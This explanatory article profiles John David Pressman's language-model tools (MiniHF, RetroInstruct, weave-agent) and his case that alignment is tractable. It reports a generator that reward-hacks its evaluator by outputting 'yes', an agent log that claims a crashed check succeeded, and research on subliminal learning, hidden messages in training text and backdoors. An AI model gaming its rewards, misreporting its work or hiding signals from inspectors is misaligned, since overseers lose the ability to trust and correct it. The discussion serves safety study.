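# John David Pressman: MiniHF, weave-agent and the case that AI alignment is tractable

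## Who is John David Pressman, and what are MiniHF and the Morpheus prompts?

John David Pressman, also known as jdp, is an independent developer who builds open-source tools for training and steering large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pressman also writes essays about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals are acceptable to the people who live with them. In these essays, Pressman treats alignment as a tricky engineering problem on which researchers already know how to make progress. This view is optimistic by the standards of the field, but Pressman rejects the idea that ordinary training will produce acceptable goals without special effort.

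Most of the work is public. The code is on GitHub, under the handle JD-P, and many of the essays are on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk. The main items up to mid-2025 are:

- 2023: *MiniHF*, software for prompting, searching with and fine-tuning language models that the user runs directly
- November 2023: *Mistral-Morpheus-7B*, a small tuned model built around a character named Morpheus
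- 2024: *RetroInstruct*, a royalty-free collection of training text, made largely with language models
- December 2024: the code and run log of weave-agent, a program in which a language model acts by writing Python
- June 2025: an encyclopedia article on Sydney, the unruly persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot
- July 2025: *On "ChatGPT Psychosis" and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay about people whom chatbots had alarmed or deluded

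Since then Pressman has written about the probability of an AI catastrophe and about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Base models and the documents they continue

MiniHF starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies usually then tune the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and further training favours the kind they rate highly.

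A base model has had none of this tuning and is poor at conversation. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 introduction to working with such models, warns that they tend to respond to a short question or instruction by repeating themselves, replying with questions or changing the subject. They do better when the user demonstrates the kind of text that should follow. For example, someone who wants to learn about tides can simply ask an assistant, but with a base model they might write the title and first paragraph of a good textbook chapter on tides and let the model continue it.

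Pressman thinks the phrase "predict the next token" sounds simpler than the process it describes, and that many people misjudge what that process involves. Pressman wrote a LessWrong post about the phrase, and gave an earlier account in the README of MiniHF, the project's introductory page. Pressman suggests that a network probably does rely on correlations between words early in training. This stops working well because some nuances of text are very hard to guess from correlation alone and the training data are far too large to memorise. At some point it becomes easier for the network to learn what the words mean.

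Pressman offers no measurements for this argument, but later research on the internals of models gives it some support. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a LessWrong post of May 2026 by another writer, points to work at the AI company Anthropic on how models compose rhyming poems. Researchers found internal structures that represent the coming rhyme before the model reaches the end of the line, and changed the model's behaviour by altering them. The phrase "next-token prediction" is accurate for a base model, but the post objects that it describes only part of the training of current assistants, which also go through reinforcement learning.

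Pressman draws a prompting method from this account, in which the user imagines "what document with the potential to exist contains what we are looking for" and then writes its beginning. The document can be fictitious, since a model will continue the log of a program that nobody has written, or the autobiography of a person who never lived, as readily as a real one. Pressman calls models used this way "literature simulators".

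### Janus, cyborgism and Pressman's distance from both

The term "simulator" comes from a 2022 post by Janus, a pseudonymous writer who experiments with base models. Janus proposed treating a language model as something like the physics of a world made of text. The text so far is the state of that world. The model turns it into probabilities for the next token, and drawing one token advances the world by a step. On this view, the model simulates every character in the text, whether a helpful assistant or a villain, but is not itself any of them. Because different draws lead to different continuations, one prompt can lead to a tree of possible texts. *The Compleat Cybornaut* defends this picture only as an aid to intuition and grants that some people get further by thinking of the models as predictors.

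Janus and Nicholas Kees coined "cyborgism" for a research approach based on this picture. People steer base models by hand, choosing among branching continuations to extend their own thinking. They usually use Loom, Janus's program, which displays the branches as a tree. One team generated five to ten continuations at each point near the start of a tree and fewer than three further in, discarding unproductive branches. The safety argument is that agency, planning and the choice of goals stay with the person, though this also limits the work to the person's speed.

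Pressman's recorded ties to this group are mainly ideas he borrowed from it. The MiniHF README credits Loom for the idea of sampling many short continuations and keeping the best, and cites one of Janus's prompts, written as imitation Python, as an example of the fictitious document. Pressman's comments in the weave-agent code also adopt Janus's idea of a "diegetic interface". In film studies, a sound is diegetic if the characters can hear it too. Similarly, everything that happens to weave-agent appears to the model as part of one long Python file, which can accommodate any event. Pressman explains that this frame reminds the model of a point of view outside whatever it is currently looking at, so that it does not get swept up in predicting that material.

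Pressman's interest in model personas also led him to write nearly all of the Wikipedia article on Sydney, a version of which he later released into the public domain. Sydney was an internal code name at Microsoft that the model behind Bing's chat feature picked up in training and used as its identity when the feature launched in February 2023. Articles like Pressman's may also matter as training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents a corpus of texts on the persona and assumes that Sydney's own writings, along with other people's writings about Sydney, entered the training data of later models.

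In *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, Pressman admits to moving in the same circles as the "LLM whisperers", people known for long and intense exchanges with language models, but agrees with Yudkowsky that many of them have lost their grip on reality. Pressman is sceptical of the press coverage, because with more than a hundred million people using ChatGPT every day, some were bound to have a first psychotic episode around the time they started using it. Pressman still thinks there is a real problem with several causes. One is that people who have heard that a chatbot is mere statistics are badly shaken when it seems to express feelings. Another is that many users cannot tell a real feature from one the model has made up. The models also flatter users, and ChatGPT's memory feature supplies personal details that the model can work into a user's delusions. Pressman's evidence is a timeline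 of news stories and posts, together with a few cases known at first hand, which is enough to suggest causes but not to show which matter most.

Pressman blames flattery on RLHF, which he calls "toxic for both LLMs and their human users", and recommends training on written principles instead. The essay's timeline makes that remedy look less certain. In it, a regular user of Claude, which Anthropic trains with such principles, complains that flattery has made it hard to trust anything language models tell him. Janus also remarks that feedback from AI seems to give models a sense of moral superiority.

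Many cyborgists dislike RLHF too, mostly because it makes a model's writing uniform. They respond by going back to base models, while Pressman builds tools for tuning them. A larger difference is who chooses between the branches of text a model generates. The MiniHF README argues that picking branches by hand is tiring, so users will always want to hand their judgment over to a reward model, a program that scores text, and let a search algorithm pick. Weave-agent goes further and has the model plan and act as well, which cyborgism reserves for people.

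Extropianism is a transhumanist philosophy, associated with Max More, that favours open-ended growth in intelligence, lifespan and capability. The word does not appear in the MiniHF README, and the software does not depend on it. Calling these tools extropian is an outsider's description of the outlook behind them.

### How MiniHF works

MiniHF dates from 2023 and was built for models such as GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter NeoX, which are far weaker than today's. The README describes it as a way to turn a prompt into a model. A user first develops a new kind of document as a prompt, in a web interface that branches each session into several continuations. The user then adds the better results to a training set and tunes the model on it, so that the model can produce that kind of document without a long prompt.

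MiniHF trains a generator, which writes text, and an evaluator, which scores it. Both are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small sets of extra weights that change the behaviour of the same underlying model while its original weights stay fixed. If the user supplies less than about ten megabytes of writing, MiniHF mixes in general text from a public dataset to keep the generator from memorising the sample.

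The evaluator is useful even before the generator is trained. MiniHF's search algorithm, Weave, uses it in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Weave produces several short continuations, has the evaluator score them, extends the promising ones and carries the scores back up the tree to guide the next round. It works like Loom, except that the evaluator chooses the branches instead of a person.

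In the first usable versions a user had to rate a great many texts before the evaluator was any help. Pressman then switched to asking an instruction-tuned model, one that already follows requests, a yes/no question about the text. The evaluator reads the question and assigns probabilities to the next token. The score, which Pressman describes as the relative log odds of the two answers, is

score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

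Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words. Using natural logarithms, the score is −0.51 + 1.61, or about 1.1. The score is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when "no" is more likely. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.06 and 0.02 would also give 1.1, even though a model with those probabilities would rarely answer "yes" or "no". The weave-agent code of 2024 puts such scores through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so 1.1 becomes 0.75.

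To train a model on values, the user writes a constitution, a list of principles phrased as yes/no questions, each with the desired answer and a weight. In Pressman's sample, a principle that the character should be scholarly has weight 1.0, and one about keeping its subagents in order has weight 0.7. Pressman's RetroInstruct README, which reprints these samples, does not explain how the weights are used in scoring. Presumably each score is multiplied by its weight before the scores are combined. If so, a response that scores 1.1 on scholarship and −0.5 on subagents would total 1.1 − 0.35 = 0.75.

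Training then runs as a loop, which is a case of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):

1. The program takes a prompt from a prepared bank.
2. The generator writes a response of 128 to 256 tokens.
3. The evaluator scores the response against the principles.
4. The program adjusts the generator so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the model it started as.

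The evaluator stays frozen throughout. If it changed along with the generator, the two could drift together, each confirming the other's errors.

Freezing the evaluator did not make the method robust. Pressman warns in the README that a generator trained for too long ends up just saying "yes". This is probably because the reward is the evaluator's probability of answering "yes", and a text full of "yes" raises that probability whatever the question was, so the generator gets a high score without learning anything about scholarship.

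MiniHF's README names *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of December 2022, as the blueprint for this approach. In Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and revises its own answers and trains on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers, and the comparisons train a separate preference model that supplies the reward. MiniHF skips the comparisons and the preference model and takes the reward directly from the yes/no question. *ZYN* (Gallego, 2023) proposed the same kind of reward in August 2023. Pressman says that MiniHF's developers had not read the closest earlier papers on tree search when they designed Weave, and that many people seemed to be having these ideas at once. He later replaced RLAIF with synthetic data as the main method.

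### The Morpheus format and what models write in it

The scholarly character in the sample constitution was first called Hermes. It is philosophically literate, takes up the user's ideas, and contains several subagents that speak in turn. Each line opens with the character's name and the speaking subagent's tag. In Pressman's illustration, a subagent called BULLY starts to insult the user, and another, ARBITER, cuts it off. Pressman later renamed both the character and the format Morpheus. The change had begun by November 2023, since *Mistral-Morpheus-7B* has the new name while the constitution and prompt bank stored with it are still labelled Hermes.

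By December 2024, weave-agent was using the format for the stage where the model considers what to do next. The character in this stage is WEAVER, and its subagents are now called personas or postures. One of them, EXPECTATION, checks whether the last action worked. Another, EMPIRICISM, is supposed to object when an inference conflicts with what the agent can observe.

In one passage of the published log, the model was playing tic-tac-toe. It held the centre, and its opponent held the top-left corner, which the program numbers 0. Under EXPECTATION, the model correctly noted that the opening move had worked. Under two more postures it recommended taking a corner, and under EMPIRICISM it copied out the board without a mistake. Under CONCLUSION it then suggested a corner such as 0 or 8, although the opponent already held 0. No posture contained a correction. The evaluator, whose question was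 partly about "high quality reasoning", gave "yes" 89.8 per cent. The error had no effect on the game because the code that the model wrote next checked which corners were free. In this passage the postures worked more as headings than as checks on one another, and the yes/no score did not reflect an obvious error.

Other outputs that Pressman has written about are much stranger. *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha* is about texts by code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, which Janus selected. Like the Morpheus outputs, they came from giving a base model an odd document to continue. They include phrases such as "the void that makes the word possible" and "the silence that speaks". On LessWrong, Pressman posted a review by another model, Claude Opus 4, in place of the essay's text. In it, Claude says the passages capture something essential about what it is like to be a language model.

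Sceptics offer a simpler explanation, that the model is playing a part set up by the prompt. *Claude's Dark Spiritual AI Futurism* gives some support to this view by describing two prompts that produced different kinds of spirituality. In a text adventure, Claude wrote cheerful New Age mysticism, quite unlike the tone that Janus and Pressman reported. Given Janus's own prompt, a series of invented prophecies to be continued year by year, it wrote dark, spiritual predictions about AI. The post's author still took the mystical themes as a sign that something significant was going on in these models.

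A harsher objection appears in the comments on *Language Ex Machina*, an essay that a base model wrote and a person assembled with Loom. One reader, who had found made-up links and a made-up quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman, called the piece "no more meaningful than a Rorschach blot". The curator answered that this was selected output and that everything in it was there for a reason. That may well be true, but then the curator deserves much of the credit. Someone who picks one of eight continuations a hundred times contributes up to 300 bits of information to the text, which makes it poor evidence of what the model would have written unaided.

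Pressman's theory of prompting favours the sceptics on this point. If a model continues a fake autobiography as readily as a real one, then it will also write a character's speech about the void when a document with that character would probably contain one. Pressman accepts this in the essay on ChatGPT, proposing that users be warned that "simulated mystical content" and apparent glitches are not real and do not mean the program is malfunctioning. But Pressman does not conclude that nothing lies behind the performance, and insists in the same essay that language models understand that they are talking to someone, work out what the reader wants to hear and supply it.

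## How do RetroInstruct and weave-agent work?

RetroInstruct grew out of Pressman's dissatisfaction with the RLAIF loop in MiniHF. He had made a version that saved every text it trained on, so that he could repeat the same updates on a fresh copy of the model. Most of the computing had gone into generating and grading those texts, and very little into updating the model. Pressman concluded that RLAIF is essentially a way of making synthetic data, which is training text written by a model or program instead of by people. This classification is now common. For example, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on tuning language models, covers AI feedback and Constitutional AI under synthetic data.

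Pressman also concluded that RLAIF was a poor way to make the data he wanted. Its main advantage is that each update can build on the one before, but few of his tasks needed that. To learn the Morpheus format, for example, the model had only its own unguided attempts and a vague yes/no question about whether they followed the format, though a simple program could have checked this exactly. RLAIF also can't reinforce a behaviour unless some response to a prompt in the bank contains it or a step towards it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by tuning their models on example instructions and answers before they began reinforcement learning.

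In the same document Pressman dismissed fancy reinforcement learning methods as mostly "costly signaling" of their authors' intelligence. That judgment has not held up. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no instruction tuning first, and that the model's success rate on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. However, the base model could already solve some of the problems, so the result is consistent with Pressman's point about samples. The reward was also much more reliable than a model's answer to a yes/no question, since a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem.

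### Building a dataset backwards

RetroInstruct takes its name from backtranslation, in which the author of a dataset starts with a good answer, has a model write a prompt that could have led to it, and then trains a model on the prompt followed by the answer. For example, a model can summarise a well-written public domain essay into an outline, then summarise the outline into a prompt. Training on the three texts in reverse order teaches a model to go from a prompt to an outline to an essay, with the human-written essay as the final output.

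The method is useful when a model does a task better in one direction than in the other. Pressman noticed that Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, was better at breaking a word into its component ideas than at guessing the word from the ideas. In the word parts dataset, a published part of RetroInstruct, the model breaks words into ideas, and the reversed pairs become training examples for guessing the word.

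Another part teaches models to write grading rubrics, and shows how several of these techniques fit together:

1. Pressman prompted a model by hand and selected 128 topics that he wanted rubrics for.
2. The model turned the topics into central questions, each broad enough to split into more specific ones.
3. It wrote a rubric for each central question.
4. It invented a prompt that could have introduced the task, which is the backtranslation step.
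5. A template, a fixed text with gaps, joined the pieces into a training example.

Pressman says that the model would fail far more often if he asked for all of this at once. For example, if each of four pieces comes out right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four are right only 66 per cent of the time. Someone who generates the pieces separately can throw away a bad one and keep the rest.

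RetroInstruct also uses the weave evaluator, MiniHF's yes/no scoring method, to decide which samples to reject, so rubrics matter to the project. A model may be unable to tell whether a scene conveys rage, but able to tell whether someone in it harms or destroys something. Suppose a scene has a 50 per cent chance of conveying rage, and a "yes" to the easier question is four times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. A "yes" then raises the probability of rage to 80 per cent. If a second, independent question is twice as likely to get a "yes" for scenes of rage, a "yes" to that too would raise the probability to 89 per cent. The questions in a rubric often overlap, however, and treating them as independent counts the same evidence twice.

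Pressman also proposed training the evaluator on questions that ordinary software can answer, such as how many characters a text contains, in the hope that it would generalise to questions software cannot answer. A data format with exact rules, such as JSON, needs no evaluator, because a program can reject every invalid sample.

With these methods, Pressman would build a collection of Morpheus conversations differently from how MiniHF did. He would write a formal grammar for the format and a few strong examples, then extend the examples by tree search guided by the constitution. He would read the results, keep the better ones and adjust the pipeline until it no longer needed his constant attention. After that, he would generate text in bulk, still reading a random sample. RLAIF would be an optional last step.

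### Can a model learn from its own output?

Pressman gives three reasons to think that a model can improve by training on its own output. Sceptics object that this output contains only what the model already knows, so training on it should add nothing. Others fear that errors will build up as each generation of models learns from the last.

A model can do more with help. A search over many attempts, or an agent that can run code and look things up, will find answers the model would rarely give straight away. Training on those answers teaches the model to produce them without that help.

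Pressman's second reason is that much of the knowledge comes from the person who writes the prompt. He imagines an oracle that supplies a string of meaningless bytes that lets a model solve algebra problems it normally cannot when the string is pasted before them. If the model were then trained on those solutions, with a plain request in place of the bytes, it would presumably get better at algebra. A carefully written prompt does the same on a smaller scale. It gets the model to do a task well, and training on the results teaches the model to do so without the prompt.

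The third reason is that errors accumulate only if generation adds more of them than filtering removes. Pressman's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A model might write a hundred bad proofs for every good one, but Lean rejects all the bad ones, so none of them reach the training data.

The argument is sound for proofs, but it depends heavily on the filter. Let p be the share of samples that are good, a the share of good samples that the filter keeps, and b the share of bad samples that it lets through. Then

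share of bad samples in the dataset = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Lean lets no bad samples through (b = 0), so none end up in the dataset, however bad the model is. Suppose instead that a filter keeps every good sample and 1 per cent of the bad ones. If the model produces a hundred bad samples for every good one, half of the filtered dataset will be bad. If eight in ten of its samples are good, only about 0.25 per cent will be bad. Nothing like Lean exists for stories and conversation, so it is very important to start with good samples, which is the purpose of the templates and backtranslation.

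A model that judges text also tends to make systematic errors. Manning, the publisher of a book on RLHF, describes human preference data as having high noise and low bias, and synthetic preference data as having low noise and high bias, in its outline of the chapter on synthetic data. Judge models also tend to prefer their own writing. Asking a judge model more often makes its answers more consistent but does not remove the bias.

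Pressman describes RetroInstruct as unfinished, with some parts published, and gives no measurements of how much it improves a model. A larger project provides better evidence for the general idea of working backwards from good text. *Updates, February 2026* (Raffel, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns real questions to chatbots into templates and matches them with passages of existing text. As in backtranslation, the answer comes first and the question is fitted to it, but the questions are based on what people actually ask instead of one developer's list of topics. Models trained from scratch on this material gave better free-form answers than models trained on equal amounts of ordinary text or other kinds of synthetic data. These results do not test the weave evaluator.

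### The plan for weave-agent

In May 2024 Pressman published the *Weave Agent Specification*, a design for an agent that could, among other things, build parts of RetroInstruct by itself. Its central idea is an action stack, a list of planned steps. Each step has an expectation of what the agent should observe if the step works, an action, and a set of yes/no questions, called evaluations, about whether it worked.

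Pressman's worked example is a dataset that teaches models to draw ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The goal is itself an item on the stack, with an expectation and nine evaluations but no action. Some evaluations are easy to check with a command, such as whether the training file exists and is valid JSON. Others need judgment, such as whether the source of the art respects copyright law and whether the collection method would cost more than $1,000.

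The agent then plans in a loop. It asks the model whether the steps now on the stack would make the evaluations pass. The stack starts empty, so the answer is no. The model diagnoses the problem and adds a step to create a project directory, along with two evaluations for that step. The loop repeats until the model predicts that the whole plan will succeed. The agent then carries out the steps, asks the evaluation questions about the real results, and returns to planning if an expectation isn't met.

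Pressman wants expectations written down because neural networks seem to be better at telling whether two things match than at noticing problems unprompted, so "Did what you expected happen?" is an easier question than "Is anything wrong?" But the planning loop stops when the model believes in its plan, so an overconfident model will stop too early.

### What the code changed

The code from Pressman's December 2024 log keeps the expectations and evaluations but drops the stack-based planning loop. Instead, the model acts by writing the next piece of the long Python file that contains its history. The file begins with the agent's source code, followed by a hand-written demonstration of how to take a turn, and the model writes the turns after that.

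On each turn, the program adds the current task and observations to the file. The model then writes its reasoning in the Morpheus format, a Python function that acts, a prediction of the result, and finally a function to check that prediction. If the action fails to run, the error message goes into the file and the model may try again, up to three attempts in all. The model sees only the opening material and the latest 60 blocks of the file, though it can search older blocks by keyword. Pressman preferred Python to a special command set because models have had a lot of training in writing code, and because a single program can combine many small actions.

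An earlier version tracked its tasks on a kanban board, which shows which jobs are waiting, in progress or done. The agent didn't update the board unless prompted. When Pressman added a stage for updating it, the agent could get stuck trying to resolve the same task over and over. It also marked tasks as finished too soon, so Pressman required tests, but these made it harder for the agent to set its own tasks.

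Pressman found the solution when he watched the agent write a program that called nonexistent subroutines. He thought the strategy looked good and rebuilt the agent to allow it. A task now works like a function call. An agent can hand part of its job to a subagent, with a description, a time limit and a specification of the result the subagent must return. The program checks the result before the parent agent continues. Models trained on a lot of code can already break up problems this way. The tradeoff is that goals can no longer change in the middle of a task.

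### Two recorded runs

In the December log, weave-agent beat a basic program at tic-tac-toe after about 22 minutes, partly by luck. The squares are numbered from 0 to 8, row by row. After two turns the opponent held 0 and 1 and needed only 2 to win. Two attempts at a strategic move crashed, and the model fell back on a function that picks a free corner at random. The only free corners were 2 and 6, and it happened to pick 2, which blocked the opponent.

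On the next turn, weave-agent could have won by taking either 5 or 6, but it mentioned neither in its written reasoning. Its first attempt at a move crashed. Its second, a program for analysing a coded message that had nothing to do with the game, also crashed. On the third attempt it used the random-corner function again and won, because the only free corner was 6. The model's own check then recorded the winning move as a failure because the check could not fetch the board afterwards.

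Weave-agent did worse at NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. *Weave-Agent gets stuck on a wall playing Nethack* (2025) logs a run in which the character was still on the first level after more than 90 minutes, standing just above a wall with a corridor to its right. The model kept pressing the key for moving down. As the design intends, it noticed that the character had not moved, but it attributed this to delays and faulty key presses. It also wrote that it had verified the key press was sent, although that check had crashed. As in the tic-tac-toe game, the evaluator scored the faulty reasoning favourably, this time with a 91 per cent "yes".

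The model did not create a subagent in either run, so the runs did not test the new task structure. They are also single runs, with no success rate or comparison with a simpler agent, and stronger models might do much better with the same code. But they show that noticing a failed expectation is not enough if the agent cannot work out why the expectation failed. Pressman has since written about weave-agent in the past tense. He has also described a plan to base its self-grading on results that a program can verify, because an agent that writes its own rewards may learn simply to reward itself.

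### Is training text safer than weights?

Pressman draws a safety proposal from this work. A model's values and habits can be stored as weights or as text that would train a model to have them. Only the weights can be run, but they are extremely hard to interpret, whereas people can read the text. Pressman therefore suggests training a model, having it write new training text, inspecting that text, and training again. A self-improving AI should by default produce "training data rather than weights", unless the task requires it to learn as it goes.

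Developers can shape a model's character through text that people can inspect. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers started with a short list of desirable traits, then generated documents about a world in which Gemini had these traits and chats in which it displayed them. After training on the chats, the model showed the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in the training data.

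However, nobody can read all of a large dataset, and random checks easily miss rare problems. If one document in a thousand is bad, someone who reads 500 at random has only a 39 per cent chance of finding one. The text might also carry signals that no reader would notice. Pressman compares a model deliberately hiding messages in its text (steganography) to watermarking, in which a company marks a model's output with a faint statistical pattern. People can defeat watermarks by having a weaker model paraphrase the text, so Pressman expects the same to work for hidden messages.

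A year later, in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that data can carry a hidden signal without any intention to hide it. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

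Bad behaviour spread in the same way. The researchers took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time. The original model never did, and models trained on numbers from harmless models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

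The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Training Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, did not give it GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights and one of them changes slightly, a small training step on the changed model's output will move the other in the same general direction, or at least not in the opposite one, whatever the output is about.

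This is a serious problem for Pressman's proposal, because when a model improves itself by writing its own training text, teacher and student share a starting point. An auditor could read all of that text and find nothing wrong. Pressman's remedy may still help, since a paraphrase replaces many of the teacher's word choices. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and that even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But the paraphrasing model should come from a different base model, or it might pass on its own traits. There is also almost nothing to paraphrase in a list of numbers.

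The weave-agent specification contains a more promising defence. To guard against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, Pressman recommends checking the agent's work with models from different providers. If another provider's model also wrote the training text, teacher and student would no longer share a starting point. But the student would then be learning from another company's model rather than improving itself.

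## Why does Pressman think alignment can be solved, and what do critics reply?

Pressman sets out his position in a long 2025 LessWrong essay about the different things people mean by AI doom, and in replies to comments on it. When one commenter took him to be saying that ordinary training would give AI the right goals, Pressman replied that he does not believe in alignment by default. He thinks that anyone who naively trains a system to please a language model acting as judge "will definitely get bad results". But he also thinks that, while researchers once could not say even in principle how to give a machine a goal like human happiness, the problem is now "merely tricky".

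According to Pressman's 2024 weave-agent specification, an aligned agent would need to have good representations of human values, seldom come up with unethical plans in the first place, and be able to write tests of its own success that hold up against reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the developers wanted. Most of his arguments are about representations and reward hacking.

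### Can a goal refer to a model's concepts?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose programmers tell it to make people happy. The AI turns people into an endlessly repeating digital recording of a drugged mental state. Bostrom says it may well realise that nobody meant this, but will still pursue the goal the programmers wrote down.

Pressman quoted this answer as an example of a failed prediction. He wrote that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the quotation shows the opposite, since Bostrom plainly says the AI may understand.

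The long exchange that followed was about whether an AI learns human concepts before or after its goal is set. In Bostrom's story, the programmers have to write the goal in ordinary code before the AI exists, and nobody knows how to define happiness in code. The AI later acquires an accurate concept of happiness, but by then it is too powerful for anyone to change its goal. Pressman inferred that Bostrom expected no usable concept to be available when the programmers set the goal. Language models, by contrast, learn what happiness means from text before developers tune their behavior.

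Pressman therefore reworded the claim to say that good representations of concepts like happiness can exist before training towards a goal begins, so a superintelligence won't be the first system to contain them. Habryka replied that he could now see the outline of an argument, though he had not checked it against Bostrom's book. Another commenter still found the wording confusing, because people don't usually say that an AI misunderstood them when a bad specification gives it the wrong goal, just as they don't say that a computer misunderstood a typing error.

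The reworded claim is correct and important. Any current assistant can explain why drugging everyone would be a poor way to make them happy. But having a concept does not make a system pursue it. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom called this the problem of loading values, not of understanding them. Developers would have to find the right concept inside the model, which they can do only roughly, and then train a system to pursue that concept rather than something merely correlated with it. The concept would also have to remain accurate when a powerful system searched for extreme ways to satisfy it.

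Today's models mostly do what people ask, but this doesn't settle the matter either. People who share Bostrom's worry reply that they always expected this behavior from systems too weak to seize power.

The MiniHF generator shows how large the gap can be. Its evaluator had a usable concept of scholarly writing, but the generator ended up just outputting "yes" because that was an easier way to score well.

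### Do different models learn the same concepts as people?

Pressman has two reasons for trusting the concepts that models learn. One is that different models seem to learn similar concepts. Under the hypothesis of convergent representations, also known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large models trained on data about the same world come to represent it in similar ways. Yudkowsky had argued that the space of possible minds is so vast that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Pressman thinks this looks untrue in practice.

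His main evidence is a method for translating between different models' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a good model gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. Each model has its own system, so the numbers from one are meaningless in another. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a translator between pairs of models using only a million embeddings from each model, made from different texts.

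The translator converts both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. The translator must also recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and roughly preserve the distances between texts.

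To test it, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a text and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other model. The closest match was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. The average cosine similarity between the translation and the correct embedding was 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

A commenter on Pressman's essay suspected that translations with such similarities lose a lot of information. The similarity figures are indeed less impressive than they look. For one pair of models, a simpler method reached 0.85 while matching almost no texts correctly. The new method reached 0.87 on the same pair but matched 95 per cent of the texts. The matches are therefore much better evidence of shared structure than the similarities.

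The same commenter objected that the models were tiny. Most had between 109 and 278 million parameters, and the largest, which Jha and colleagues paired with only one other model, had 4 billion. The results were also much weaker on unfamiliar material. With medical records, the translator found the right match every time for some pairs of models and only 1 per cent of the time for others. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it succeeded between 0 and 72 per cent of the time.

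Later work has weakened the broader hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity measures rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Another reason is that, for a fixed number of samples, representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance.

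Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data, so that one model's representation of a text was paired with the other model's representation of a different text. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are close neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a later review of these results, the match in neighbours still increases with scale.

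*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a more sceptical paper, covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on CKA. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture. However, CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, which may explain part of the gap. The paper also found that the models resembled each other mostly in how they process input, and less in the later stages where they reach a decision.

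Pressman does not need all models to have identical concepts. If they agree that grief is closer to sorrow than to surprise, a developer can make use of that agreement. But it is much weaker than sharing a concept of human welfare precise enough to optimise. Pressman also accepts that convergence reveals little about goals, since two models could have the same picture of the world and use it for very different purposes.

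### Are those concepts robust?

Pressman's other reason for trusting models' concepts comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gives the wrong answer. For instance, adding a little noise to a photograph of an apple can make an image classifier label it a dog. Many people conclude that such a classifier cannot have anything like a human concept of an apple.

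In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make image classifiers work more like human vision. Their classifier receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with added noise and small shifts that imitate eye movements. It also combines predictions from several internal layers, because earlier layers often still classify the image correctly when an attack fools the final layer. It uses a prediction that several layers support and ignores the most extreme ones, so that one badly fooled layer does not decide the result.

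They reported that the classifier still identified about 72 per cent of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and about 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The changes needed to fool it also looked meaningful to people. For example, an attack meant to make it see a cat tended to produce something like a cat. Pressman took this as a sign that the features inside such networks are closer to human ones than critics had thought, though he noted that the method did not fully solve the problem.

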